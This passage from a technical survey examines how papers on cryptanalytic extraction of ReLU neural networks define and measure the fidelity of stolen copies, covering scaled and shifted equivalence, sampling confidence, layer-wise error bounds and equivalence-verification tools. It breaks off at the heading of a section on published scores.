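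When a network has several outputs, the paper uses the largest error among them to calculate ε. The adjusted network's ε therefore depends on the reference class. Suppose the copy returns 0, −0.99 and −3.01 instead of 0, −1 and −3, so that ε is 0.01 at this input. With dog as the reference, the victim's adjusted logits are 1, 0 and −2 and the copy's are 0.99, 0 and −2.02, so ε is 0.02. Changing the reference can at most double or halve ε.

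If the oracle returns only the top m scores, each query reveals the logit differences among those m classes. This can interrupt the search for critical points. Suppose m is 2, and the oracle returns scores for classes 1 and 2 at one starting point and for classes 3 and 4 at another. The attacker then has no logit difference to compare between the two points. The PReLU attack moves the points towards each other until their top-m lists share at least two classes. The attacker still aims to recover the adjusted network.

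When a model returns only a label and its probability q, a query reveals the full set of probabilities if there are two classes, because the other probability is 1 − q. With more classes, it reveals only the sum of the other probabilities. For example, a score of 0.705 for cat means that dog and horse have a combined probability of 0.295, but doesn't show how much of that belongs to each.

### Equivalence up to a constant factor

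A label shows only which side of a decision boundary an input is on, but an attacker can still locate the boundary by binary search and measure its slope. For f(x) = 4x₁ − 2x₂ + 6, an attacker who starts on the boundary and moves 1 in the x₁ direction has to move 2 in the x₂ direction to get back to it. This gives the ratio of the two weights, 4 to −2, but not their size, because 2x₁ − x₂ + 3 has the same boundary and gives the same labels.

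In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues repeat this measurement for every input direction. This gives them the direction perpendicular to the boundary, but not how steeply the output changes.

Chen and colleagues extended the definitions to allow for this in their 2024 paper on hard labels. Their extended functionally equivalent extraction requires

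f̂(x) = c·f(x) for every x in X

where c is one fixed number greater than 0. A negative c would reverse the labels. The (ε, δ) version requires that some fixed c > 0 exists for which

Pr over x ∈ S of [ |f̂(x) − c·f(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

Their attack works only on victim models with a single output, which return "yes" when f(x) > 0. Adding a constant to f would generally move the decision boundary, so the labels fix the output's zero level, and the definition leaves only the output's scale undetermined.

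Taken literally, the (ε, δ) version has a loophole, because c can be arbitrarily small. For example, if the victim is f(x) = x − 0.5 on [0, 1], the copy always returns 0, and c = 2 × 10⁻⁶, then |0 − c·f(x)| never exceeds 10⁻⁶. The copy is therefore (10⁻⁶, 0)-equivalent to the victim in the extended sense, although it gives the wrong label on half of the inputs. The same trick works for any ε > 0 and any victim whose outputs are bounded on S.

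The experiments by Chen and colleagues do not rely on this loophole. Their attack normalises the weights it recovers, which fixes c at a value they can calculate from the victim's weights. They then compare the copy's weights with those an error-free attack would have produced. The resulting ε is in the copy's units, so it must be divided by c before it is compared with a score from a raw-output attack. For the copy that always returns 0, ε/c is 0.5, which is as large as the victim's largest output. A relative version would also expose this copy, since its relative error is 1 wherever the victim's output is not zero.

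### Whether a scaled copy is a perfect substitute

Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker can use a copy with f̂(x) = c·f(x) as a "perfect substitute" for the victim. This is true for some purposes, such as finding adversarial examples, because the copy gives the same label as the victim on every input and its gradients point in the same direction.

Its confidence scores are wrong, however, unless c is 1. If the victim's raw output is 1, the sigmoid function gives a score of 0.731. A copy with c = 10 gives 0.99995, and one with c = 0.1 gives 0.525. Such a copy would mislead an attacker checking whether a record was in the training data. A single accurate score from the victim would be enough to work out c, provided f(x) is not zero at that input.

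Without further assumptions, the labels determine only where f is positive, which is not enough to recover f up to a constant factor. Multiplying f by any function p that is positive everywhere, such as p(x) = 1 + x², preserves the sign of the output and therefore every label. Recovery up to a constant factor depends on restricting the class of models, here to ReLU networks with a known architecture. This rules out most choices of p, since p(x)·f(x) must also be a network of that kind.

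Chen and colleagues' method shows how the restriction helps. For each linear piece of the network, they divide the slopes and the constant by the absolute value of the first slope, provided it is not zero. This removes the scale, which can't be determined from labels and could differ from piece to piece. But all the pieces share the same weights, so their scales are linked. They found that for a network with n hidden neurons, n + 1 suitably chosen patterns of active and inactive neurons are enough to recover the weights.

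Even a known architecture isn't always enough. Consider this 1-2-1 network:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + v·ReLU(x − 5) − 1

For every v ≥ 0, the output is positive exactly when x is greater than 1, so the labels don't depend on v. However, the networks with v = 1 and v = 100 are not constant multiples of each other. At x = 2 the output is 1 for every v, so the constant c would have to be 1, but at x = 10 the two networks output 14 and 509.

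The second neuron causes the problem because it switches on at x = 5, away from the decision boundary. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in their hard-label paper that they cannot recover a neuron that plays no part in shaping the boundary, but they consider this case unlikely in normally trained networks. With one input, the boundary is only a few isolated points, but with many inputs it is a large surface that a neuron's switching surface can cross in many places. Still, the result of equivalence up to a constant applies to networks that meet such conditions, and labels alone do not guarantee it.

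### How other papers state their goals

For classifiers with any number of classes, Carlini and colleagues state the goal of their hard-label attack in terms of weights. They want the victim's parameters up to rounding errors and unavoidable symmetries, such as the order of the hidden neurons. They note that using k times as many bits shrinks the rounding errors exponentially, while the cost of the arithmetic grows only by a factor of k². However, extra precision cannot reveal the overall scale of the logits or a common shift, so the unavoidable symmetries have to include both. In terms of outputs, the corresponding goal would be

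f̂ᵢ(x) = c·fᵢ(x) + t(x) for every class i

Chen and colleagues' 2026 paper on algebraic hard-label attacks returns to the original definition, with no c or t(x). Their attack also recovers the perpendiculars to the boundary only up to an unknown factor, so it could not determine the scale of the logits from labels alone. Their experiments mostly score individual hidden layers or the convolutional part of a network, where a researcher who knows the victim's weights can correct each neuron's scale before comparing.

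Abad and colleagues start from the full list of raw outputs, so they need neither c nor t(x). In their terms, the goal of "fidelity extraction" is a copy that gives exactly the same output as the original on any input, and "parameter extraction" goes further by recovering the weights up to changes that preserve the function. Jagielski and colleagues use "fidelity extraction" for agreement on a chosen distribution.

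Their paper shows what an attacker gains by reading all the outputs at once. Suppose a neuron feeds two outputs:

f₁(x) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and f₂(x) = −ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

When the neuron switches on, the slopes of f₁ change by (6, −3) and those of f₂ by (−2, 1). Both changes are multiples of the incoming weights (2, −1), so either output is enough to find the ratio of those weights. Comparing the two changes also gives the ratio of the outgoing weights, 3 to −1. Abad and colleagues say that this extra information does not directly strengthen end-to-end attacks.

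| Version | What it leaves undetermined | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Same raw outputs, exactly or to within ε | Only weight symmetries and errors within the tolerance | Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov; Abad and colleagues (exact form); *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, for raw outputs; Chen and colleagues in 2026, for hard labels |
| Relative error of at most ε | The same, but the error has no value where f(x) = 0 | *Navigating the Deep* |
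| Same outputs after subtracting a reference logit | A common shift t(x) of all logits | *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, for all scores and top-m scores |
| f̂(x) = c·f(x), exactly or to within ε | The overall scale c | Chen and colleagues in 2024, for hard labels with one output |
| Same weights up to rounding and unavoidable symmetries | The order and scale of hidden neurons and, with hard labels, c and t(x) | Carlini and colleagues, for hard labels with any number of classes |

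## Estimating ε by sampling inputs

Researchers can't run two networks on every input in a continuous domain, so they often run them on a large random sample and look at the differences. For δ = 10⁻⁹, Carlini and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Draw 10⁹ inputs from S.
2. Run the victim and the copy on each input.
3. Calculate |f(x) − f̂(x)| each time.
4. Report the largest difference as ε.

The test takes less than an hour per network. A sample of 10⁹ inputs with δ = 10⁻⁹ allows one failure, so the reported ε could be the second-largest difference. It is instead the largest, which makes the test stricter.

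Only someone who holds the victim's weights can easily run this test. An attacker would have to send another 10⁹ queries to the oracle, about 340 times the roughly 3 million needed to extract the 784-128-1 network.

### How much confidence a sample gives

Suppose a copy's error exceeds ε on one input in 1,000, and someone tests it on 1,000 random inputs. Each input has a 0.999 chance of showing no error above ε, so the chance that the whole test finds none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

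The same calculation works for any failure rate p and any number n of independent draws:

Pr[no failure in n draws] = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵖⁿ

With p = 10⁻⁹ and n = 10⁹, this is e⁻¹, again about 37%. The largest difference in a sample of 10⁹ inputs is therefore a valid ε for δ = 10⁻⁹ with about 63% confidence, meaning that about 63% of such samples would give a large enough ε. If Carlini and colleagues had discarded the largest difference, the confidence would have been 26%.

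Reaching 95% confidence requires (1 − δ)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

n ≈ ln(20)/δ ≈ 3/δ

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For δ = 10⁻⁹, it requires about 3 × 10⁹ draws, which would take less than three hours at the speed reported in 2020. Alternatively, the existing 10⁹ draws support δ = 3 × 10⁻⁹ with 95% confidence.

Smaller samples support much weaker claims. Ito and colleagues compared labels on 100,000 random inputs, and for one of their four networks the copy and the victim agreed on all of them. By the rule of three, the labels could still differ on up to 3 × 10⁻⁵ of inputs.

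A larger sample may hardly change ε. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the largest of 100,000 is typically about 4.4 standard deviations and the largest of 10⁹ about 6.1, so ε grows by a factor of only 1.4. The extra samples mainly help find rare failures that don't fit the bell curve, such as those caused by a neuron that the attack missed and that few inputs activate.

### Reaching both sides of every neuron

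A sample can test only the behaviour that its inputs trigger. The toy network f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x − 4) + 1 has its bend at x = 2. If S is the interval from 0 to 1, the neuron is always off, and a copy that always returns 1 matches f on every sampled input. If S is the interval from 3 to 5, the neuron is always on, and the straight line 6x − 11 matches f on every sampled input. The interval from 0 to 5 includes inputs on both sides of the bend, and each copy differs from f on one side.

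Of the two domains that Carlini and colleagues describe, the ball is much better than the cube at including points on both sides of a neuron's boundary, where the neuron switches between off and on. For a neuron in the first hidden layer with incoming weights a and bias b, this boundary is a flat surface at a distance of |b|/‖a‖ from the origin, where ‖a‖ is the length of the weight vector. With 784 inputs, the ball has a radius of 784, so it includes points on both sides if this distance is less than 784.

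The cube may also contain inputs on both sides of a neuron, but a random sample may include inputs from only one side. Consider a neuron with 784 incoming weights of 1/28 each and a bias of −12. Its input is 28 times the average pixel value, minus 12. For uniformly random pixels, this has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 0.29. The neuron is off only when its input falls almost seven standard deviations below the mean, which happens about twice in a trillion draws. A sample of 10⁹ would almost certainly test only the "on" side. Yet MNIST digits, with pixels scaled to run from 0 to 1, have an average pixel value of about 0.13, which gives this neuron an input of about −8, so it is off for a typical digit. On the ball, the same neuron is on for about a third of uniformly drawn inputs, so a sample tests both sides thoroughly.

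Even a very large domain may not include inputs that switch every neuron in the later layers. *Navigating the Deep* uses a box centred on the origin with a radius of 1,000, chosen so that few neurons are always on or always off. In an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, 57 of the 64 hidden neurons switched somewhere in this box. Some of the other seven may be dead on every possible input.

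### How the size of the domain changes the score

If one of the copy's slopes is slightly wrong, the error grows with distance from the origin. A uniformly random point in the 784-dimensional cube is typically about 16 from the origin. Almost all points in the ball lie close to its surface, about 784 from the origin. The same copy could therefore have an ε roughly 48 times larger on the ball than on the cube, which adds 5.6 to the exponent when a paper writes ε as a power of two.

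A relative error largely avoids this, because the victim's output also tends to grow with distance. But on a large domain, errors in the biases can have little effect on it. Suppose a first-layer neuron has a weight vector of length 1, and the copy's bias is off by 0.1. In the box used by *Navigating the Deep*, this neuron's input is typically in the hundreds, so the bias error changes it by about one part in 6,000. On a real image, the input might be around 1, and the same error would change it by 10%. A low relative error on this box would therefore be weak evidence that a copy's biases are accurate, though the biases in the paper's copies may still be accurate.

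According to the paper, a slightly smaller domain should also substantially improve one of the reported results. In the CIFAR-10 network, the attack failed to recover a weight that affects the output only when a particular pair of neurons is active, which happens on 23% of the box. Shrinking the box should reduce this share, but it would not improve the copy itself.

### Random inputs and natural data

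In high dimensions, random inputs look nothing like the victim's training data. If every pixel of a 784-pixel image is uniformly random between 0 and 1, the image looks like grey static, and its average brightness is almost always between 0.45 and 0.55. A sample of any realistic size would contain no image as dark as a typical MNIST digit.

Gaussian inputs are even further from real images. Ito and colleagues draw each of the 784 inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about half of the "pixels" are negative. The chance that none of them is negative is 2⁻⁷⁸⁴. The chance is the same for inputs drawn uniformly from the ball, so a sample of 10⁹ from either distribution would almost certainly contain no valid image.

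High label agreement on random inputs can also mean little if the victim gives most of them the same label. If it labels 98% of Gaussian noise inputs as an 8, a copy that always outputs "8" will agree with it on 98% of them. Reporting how often the victim assigns each label would show whether this is a problem.

A test set measures fidelity on natural data instead, which leaves most of the domain untested. The number of available images also limits how small a δ the test can support. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so even perfect agreement on all of them supports only δ = 3 × 10⁻⁴, and only for digits like those in the set. Fidelity on random inputs and fidelity on test images are different properties, so a paper would need to report both scores to show both.

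### What papers have sampled since 2020

| Work | Inputs | Number of draws | What it compares | Smallest δ at 95% confidence, if no draw fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Cube or ball, distribution not stated | 10⁹ | Raw outputs | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | Random inputs | 10⁶ | Labels | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| *Navigating the Deep*, 2025 | Box of radius 1,000 | Described only as a large set | Relative error | Not applicable |
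| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Standard Gaussian | 100,000 | Labels | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |

The last column doesn't apply to *Navigating the Deep* because its copies are known to fail on part of the box. The paper defines coverage as the share of random inputs whose output depends on no unrecovered weight. It estimates this share and uses the remainder to choose δ, which gives 0.26 for the CIFAR-10 network and 0.25 for an MNIST network. This separates failures caused by missing weights from those caused by imprecise ones. A sample of 10,000 draws would be enough to estimate a δ of this size to within about one percentage point.

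Ito and colleagues define their score more completely than the other papers by naming a distribution as well as a domain. However, they use ε for the share of inputs on which the labels differ, where Definition 1 uses δ. The choice of distribution also affects which neurons they count. They call a neuron "almost-dead" if it is active on at most 1% of standard Gaussian inputs, and exclude such neurons when they report that the attack recovered every neuron. A neuron that is almost dead on Gaussian noise could be active on many real images.

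The table leaves out two papers that report scores only for δ = 0: *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* and the 2026 paper on hard-label attacks by Chen and colleagues. The hard-label attack doesn't always produce a complete copy. In one network, it recovered only 26 of the 64 neurons in the third layer, so there was no finished model to run on sampled inputs.

### The floor set by 64-bit arithmetic

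Rounding limits how small a measured ε can be. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, so neighbouring numbers are 2⁻⁵² apart between 1 and 2, and 2⁻⁴³ apart between 512 and 1,024. This limit therefore rises with the size of the outputs, which is another reason the domain matters.

Even reordering the neurons can change the last digits, because the computer then adds their outputs in a different order and rounds the total after each addition. In 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 gives 0.6. The difference is 2⁻⁵³.

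A neuron with 784 inputs adds 784 products. If the running total stays around 1 and the rounding errors partly cancel, they add up to roughly √784 · 2⁻⁵³, or about 2⁻⁴⁸. If the errors all have the same sign, their total is closer to 2⁻⁴³. An ε in this range may come from rounding in the test rather than a flaw in the copy. The smallest sampled ε in the 2020 paper, 2⁻⁴⁵·⁵ for the 80-40-20-1 network, is probably only a few powers of two above the rounding error.

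Papers write ε as a power of two because the exponent shows roughly how many binary digits after the point are correct. Multiplying the exponent by 0.301 converts it to a power of ten. For the 784-32-1 network, Carlini and colleagues report an ε of 2⁻²⁸·⁸, which is about 10⁻⁸·⁶⁷, or 2 × 10⁻⁹. The outputs therefore differ by at most about two billionths on the sampled inputs. If the outputs are around 1, this error is about 2²⁴ times the rounding level of 2⁻⁵³, so it comes from the extraction rather than from rounding in the test.

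A difference of 1 between two exponents is a factor of 2, and a difference of 10 is a factor of about 1,000. Small differences may not mean much, because the exponent also depends on the domain. For bell-shaped errors, changing the domain could change the exponent by 5 or more, while repeating the test with new random inputs would typically change it by about 0.05.

### What a reproducible score requires

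The sampling procedure is only part of what another researcher would need to know. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) found that some improvements reported in earlier work came from unfair comparisons. Some papers had compared models trained on random data with models trained on standard benchmarks, or networks of different sizes. Others had used different random choices in training or in the attack. To make a sampled score reproducible, a paper should state:

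- **The domain and the distribution.** "A ball of radius 784" is not enough. Drawing uniformly by volume puts almost every input near the surface, while drawing the distance from the centre uniformly puts half of them within 392 of the origin.
- **The scale of the inputs.** Pixels may run from 0 to 255 or from 0 to 1, and the domain should use the same scale as the training data.
- **The number of draws and the random seed.** The paper should also give the confidence level and say whether ε is the largest difference or a quantile.
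- **The error measure.** An absolute ε needs the typical size of the victim's outputs beside it, and label agreement needs the share of inputs in each class.
- **How many neurons switch on the sample.** A neuron that is always on or always off has not had a full test.
- **The arithmetic used for both models.** JAX, the software library that Carlini and colleagues used, computes in 32 bits unless the user switches on 64-bit numbers.
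- **The victim.** Other researchers need its architecture, training data and training seed, or preferably its weights.
- **The attack runs.** This includes the attack's own random seed, the number of failed runs, and whether the attacker had to recover every layer or received the earlier layers without errors.

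## Bounding the error on every input

The largest difference in a random sample is only a lower bound on the maximum error, since an untested input could produce a larger one. A score with δ = 0 requires an upper bound that holds on all of S. Calculating the exact maximum is NP-hard, so Carlini and colleagues calculate an upper bound on it instead. Their main method compares the copy's weights with the victim's.

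### Aligning the copy with the victim

An attack usually recovers the neurons in a different order and on a different scale from the victim's. Subtracting one weight matrix from the other would then give large differences even for a perfect copy. Alignment removes them in four steps:

1. Match each row of the copy's first weight matrix with a row of the victim's.
2. Multiply each matched row and its bias by a positive number s that brings the row as close as possible to the victim's.
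3. Put the columns of the copy's next weight matrix in the same order and divide each column by its s, so that the copy still computes the same function.
4. Repeat for the next hidden layer.

The output layer keeps its order and scale.

Suppose an attack on the toy network 3·ReLU(2x − 4) + 1 produces the copy 1.5005·ReLU(4.004x − 8) + 1. Rescaling the copy with s = ½ gives 3.001·ReLU(2.002x − 4) + 1, whose weights are easy to compare with the victim's.

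Carlini and his co-authors match the rows with a greedy algorithm, which takes the best available pair at each step without changing earlier matches. With 32 neurons, there are 1,024 pairs to compare, rather than 32! possible orders. Greedy matching can pair the wrong rows when several point in the same direction. For example, ReLU(x − 3), ReLU(x − 3.5) and ReLU(x − 4) all have a weight of 1, so only their biases distinguish them.

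### Passing the error through the layers

Once the networks are aligned, the next step is to work out how far apart their outputs can be. Let h be the vector that enters a layer of the victim, and ĥ the vector that enters the same layer of the aligned copy. The victim's layer computes Ah + b and the copy's computes Âĥ + b̂. The difference between the two results splits into three parts:

(Âĥ + b̂) − (Ah + b) = Â(ĥ − h) + (Â − A)h + (b̂ − b)

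The first part is the error from earlier layers after it has passed through the copy's weights. The second comes from errors in this layer's weights, and the third from errors in its biases.

To turn this into a bound, let ‖v‖ be the length of a vector v, and ‖M‖ the largest factor by which a matrix M can lengthen a vector (its largest singular value). If e is the largest possible length of ĥ − h, and R is the largest length of h on the domain, then the new error is at most

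‖Â‖·e + ‖Â − A‖·R + ‖b̂ − b‖

Applying ReLU to two numbers never moves them further apart, so this also bounds the error entering the next layer. Both networks receive the same x, so e starts at 0. The value of e after the output layer is a valid ε for δ = 0.

For the toy network and its aligned copy on the domain [0, 10], the calculation has two steps:

- **Hidden layer:** 2.002·0 + 0.002·10 + 0 = 0.02
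- **Output layer:** 3.001·0.02 + 0.001·16 + 0 = 0.07602

The 16 is the largest output of the victim's hidden neuron, reached at x = 10. At that input the victim returns 49 and the copy returns 49.07602, so the bound equals the true error.

In a larger network, the exact value of R is also hard to find after the first layer. One can use an upper limit instead, since a layer's output vector is never longer than ‖A‖·R + ‖b‖. In the example this gives 2·10 + 4 = 24 instead of 16, and the final bound rises to 0.08402.

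The recurrence holds for any pairing of neurons and any positive scale factors. Poor alignment can therefore make the bound too large to be useful, but never smaller than the true error. Without the alignment step, the copy 1.5005·ReLU(4.004x − 8) + 1 would get a bound of about 60, although its true error is still 0.07602.

Like sampled scores, the bound depends on the domain. With 784 inputs, vectors in the ball can be up to 28 times as long as the longest in the cube, so errors in the first layer's weights contribute 28 times as much to the bound.

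### Why the bound can be loose

Lengths ignore signs, so the recurrence cannot take account of errors that cancel. Consider this victim and copy on [0, 10]:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 5) and f̂(x) = ReLU(1.001x) − ReLU(1.001x − 5)

The true error never exceeds 0.005. Once both neurons are on, each is off by 0.001x, and the subtraction cancels these errors. The recurrence gives a bound of 0.02, four times too large, because it allows for the two errors adding up. It also treats the worst input for one layer as the worst for every other layer, so the gap tends to grow with depth.

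The same method works for the convolutional networks that Chen and colleagues attacked in their 2026 paper on max pooling. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small block of neurons. If the blocks don't overlap, as in the paper's experiments, pooling cannot lengthen the error vector.

A convolution is a matrix product in which the same few weights appear in every row. In one of their networks, a 5 × 5 filter maps 1,024 inputs to 784 outputs. If each filter weight is off by at most η, then ‖Â − A‖ is at most 25η. For a fully connected layer with the same number of inputs and outputs and the same error bound on each weight, it could be as high as 896η.

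Comparing weights requires a complete copy of the network. For a version of LeNet-5, an image classifier, Chen and colleagues recovered the convolutional part and 93.33% of the weights in the first fully connected layer. They report no ε for that experiment. One could set the missing weights to zero and apply the recurrence, but the bound would include the full size of every missing weight, even for neurons that are dead on the domain.

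### The formula in the 2020 paper

The recurrence printed in the 2020 paper is different. In the notation above, it puts the new error at no more than

‖Â − A‖·e + ‖b̂ − b‖

The printed formula multiplies the weight error by the incoming error, so it matches neither of the first two terms in the full recurrence. In the worked example, e starts at 0 and the biases are exact, so the formula gives a bound of 0. If e starts at the largest input, 10, the formula gives 0.02 after the hidden layer and 0.00002 at the output, which is about 3,800 times too small.

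The paper doesn't make clear which formula its authors used in practice, but some of their results cannot have come from the printed one. For the 784-32-1 network, they report that no weight or bias is off by more than 2⁻³⁰·². The first term of the printed formula multiplies two tiny errors, so it would be negligible at the output. The second term is the error in a single bias, so the formula would give at most about 2⁻³⁰·². Their random sample contained an error of 2⁻²⁸·⁸, and their published bound is 2⁻²⁷·⁴, both of which are larger. They may have used the full recurrence or the mixed-integer method described below.

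The bound for the 80-40-20-1 network, 2⁻⁴⁰·⁴, is harder to interpret because it is smaller than the largest error in the weights and biases, 2⁻³⁹·⁷. The full recurrence can produce such a result only if the network shrinks the error before it reaches the output. If the largest error is in a first-layer weight, for example, the longest input in the cube multiplies it by √80, or about 8.9. The remaining layers would then have to shrink this larger error to about 7% of its size. This is possible, but the paper doesn't report the matrix norms that would confirm it. The figure is therefore weaker evidence of a worst-case bound than it appears, although the close match between the weights does not depend on the formula.

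Later papers adopted the method without correcting the formula. In their 2024 paper on hard labels, Chen and colleagues say that their layer-by-layer calculation is the same as in 2020 and do not repeat it. In one experiment with a 512-2-1 network, the largest parameter error was 2⁻¹⁶·⁸⁸ and the bound was 2⁻¹²·²¹, about 25 times larger. The printed formula, starting from e = 0, would give at most about 2⁻¹⁶·⁸⁸, so it does not explain this bound either. The full recurrence can produce a value of this size because it multiplies the weight errors by the length of the input. In 2026, Chen and colleagues also used the method in their algebraic attack on hard-label networks, and they describe the result as an upper bound on the maximum output error.

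These bounds can distinguish between copies that perform equally well on label tests. In the 2024 experiments, two extractions of a 512-2-1 network both matched the victim's label on every one of a million random inputs. The second used a more precise search for the decision boundary, and its bound was 2⁻¹⁹·⁸⁴, about 200 times smaller than the first one's.

### Searching for the worst input with a solver

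Carlini and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't require matching neurons. It expresses the two networks as a mixed-integer linear programme (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver then looks for the input with the largest error.

ReLU is not linear, so each hidden neuron needs a binary variable a, which is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. Suppose the neuron's input z always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U. A standard way to describe its output y is

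y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ U·a, y ≤ z − L·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y to equal z. If a = 0, the first and third force y to equal 0. The solver maximises f̂(x) − f(x) and then f(x) − f̂(x), and the larger of the two results is the maximum error.

The toy network and its aligned copy have one hidden neuron each, which gives four combinations:

| Victim's neuron | Copy's neuron | Inputs in [0, 10] | Largest error |
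|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 to about 1.998 | 0 |
| Off | On | About 1.998 to 2 | 0.012004 |
| On | On | 2 to 10 | 0.07602 |
| On | Off | None | None |

Within each combination, both networks are linear and the problem is easy, but there can be a huge number of combinations. Comparing a 784-32-1 network with its copy takes up to 64 binary variables, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations. The 80-40-20-1 network and its copy need up to 120 variables, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶ combinations. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, and a neuron that is always on or always off needs no binary variable. But the running time can still grow exponentially, and Carlini and his co-authors say the method is limited to small networks.

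The shape of the domain also matters. The cube can be encoded directly in a MILP because its limits are linear. A ball needs a quadratic constraint, so one would have to use a solver that accepts such constraints or enclose the ball in a larger box.

In theory this method gives the exact maximum, but solvers work to a tolerance, which Carlini and his co-authors put at 10⁻¹⁰ at best. That is about 145 times larger than 2⁻⁴⁰·⁴, the published bound for the 80-40-20-1 network, so a solver could not confirm that bound. For the most accurate copies, comparing the weights therefore gives a tighter bound. This method is more useful for less accurate copies and for those whose weights cannot be aligned.

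### When the outputs match but the weights do not

Carlini and colleagues could not align the weights of some copies with those of their victims, even though the copies were (2⁻⁴⁵, 10⁻⁹)-equivalent to the victims. They suspected that networks have more symmetries than permutation and rescaling. Later work has shown that some ReLU networks do, while others have only these two.

The three-neuron flip from the section on identical weights shows how alignment can fail:

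f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

f̂(x) = ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(−x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

These functions are identical, but each of the copy's rows points in the opposite direction to one of the victim's, and no positive scale factor can reverse it. A greedy algorithm that compares directions might pair (1, 0) with (1, 1) and (−1, −1) with (−1, 0), which leaves (0, 1) with (0, −1). On the square [0,1]², with no rescaling, the recurrence then gives

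√6·√2·√3 = 6

Here √6 is the norm of the weight difference, √2 is the length of the longest input, and √3 is the norm of the output weights. The bound is valid but useless, because the true error is 0 and the victim's output on this square never exceeds 2. A MILP solver would find a maximum error of 0, up to its tolerance, because it compares only the outputs.

Alignment can fail for reasons other than hidden symmetries, and the failure alone doesn't identify the cause. A neuron with a tiny outgoing weight can have completely wrong incoming weights and hardly affect the output. The greedy algorithm may have paired the wrong neurons when a good match existed. The copy may also have a real fault on a share of inputs so small that the random sample missed it.

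### Tools for verifying equivalence

Engineers face a similar problem when they compress a network to run on a smaller device and want to prove that it still behaves like the original. Teuber and colleagues study two properties such a proof can establish. Two networks are ε-equivalent if their outputs differ by less than ε on every input in a chosen set. They are top-1-equivalent if they always choose the same class.

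Apart from the strict inequality, ε-equivalence is the same as (ε, 0)-functional equivalence. Existing verification tools could therefore check an extracted copy if the networks are small enough.

**MILPEquiv**, by Kleine Büning and co-authors, uses a mixed-integer programme and can compare networks with different structures. It can also find the largest region around a given input on which the property holds. Teuber and colleagues report that it works well on several small cases, such as two MNIST networks with 64 inputs and 84 ReLUs in total. The 784-32-1 network and its copy have fewer ReLUs (64 in total) but many more inputs, and the 80-40-20-1 pair has 120 ReLUs.

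**ReluDiff and NeuroDiff**, by Paulsen and co-authors, track the range of possible differences between matching neurons. This gives much tighter bounds than calculating each network's output range separately. On [0, 10], the toy network's output lies between 1 and 49 and its copy's between 1 and 49.07602, so subtracting the ranges shows only that the difference is between −48 and 48.07602.

Tracking the difference directly gives a range of 0 to 0.02 after the hidden layer and 0 to 0.07602 at the output. The full form of the 2020 paper's recurrence is a coarser version of this, using one number per layer instead of a range for each neuron.

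These two tools are fast when one network is a rounded version of the other, but they slow down as the weight differences grow and do not work on networks with different structures. Once its neurons are aligned with the victim's, a good extracted copy has the same structure and nearly the same weights, so the tools should work well on it. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) develops the same approach of reasoning about the differences between networks.

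**Geometric path enumeration**, which Teuber and colleagues extended from one network to two, sends a whole set of inputs through the networks at once:

1. Start with a set of inputs defined by linear constraints.
2. Pass it through the victim one neuron at a time, splitting the set wherever a neuron can be both on and off.
3. Pass each of the resulting pieces through the copy, splitting again where necessary.
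4. On each final piece, both networks are linear, so a linear programme can find the largest difference.

For the toy pair, this produces the three intervals in the table above. The middle interval, from about 1.998 to 2, is very thin because a neuron and its near-identical copy switch at almost the same place. Such thin pieces are a typical difficulty, and Teuber and colleagues warn that they can double the work and cause numerical errors in the solver. Their program therefore uses exact fractions to check that a piece is empty before discarding it. They recommend the method of Paulsen and co-authors for networks that differ only by rounding, and the same advice would apply to very accurate extracted copies.

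To reduce the number of splits, a verifier can replace the exact set with a slightly larger one of a simpler shape. This lets it prove equivalence faster, but if the proof fails, it may still have to split the set. Teuber and colleagues tested their program on altered MNIST networks and on ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons each. An early version took 54,390 seconds (about 15 hours) on nine test cases. The finished program beat MILPEquiv on four of five ε-equivalence benchmarks and was also better at finding inputs that disprove equivalence.

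Checking top-1 equivalence takes an extra step. For each class, the verifier selects the inputs on which the victim chooses that class, then checks that the copy also gives that class the highest output on all of them. With ten classes, this can require 90 comparisons for every piece.

On a large domain, almost no extracted classifier would have this property, because rounding errors usually shift its decision boundary slightly. The property is more useful in a small region around a particular image, far from the victim's decision boundary.

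### Who can run these checks

All of these methods need the weights of both networks. Researchers can use these methods because they trained the victim or downloaded it. An attacker can't, because it doesn't have the victim's weights. A provider that suspects theft has the victim's weights, but if the suspected copy is available only through an oracle, the provider can test it only with queries.

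Attackers therefore have to judge their copies by other means. The 2024 attack by Chen and colleagues generates many candidate copies and has to discard the wrong ones. It first checks that each candidate reproduces the linear pieces recovered during the attack and that its signs match the guesses used to build it. Some wrong candidates pass both tests, so the attack also compares the remaining candidates' labels with the victim's on random inputs. This last test adds little work because the attacker can reuse labels collected earlier, but no score on it can establish that δ = 0.

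## What published extractions have scored

Some published extractions are end-to-end, and others are assisted. An end-to-end extraction recovers the complete network from queries and background knowledge such as the architecture. In an assisted extraction, the researchers use their own copy of the victim to supply part of the answer, such as the correct weights of the earlier layers, and test only the next step. This can show that the step works on a large network, but not that an attacker could have reached it.

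### The 2020 scores

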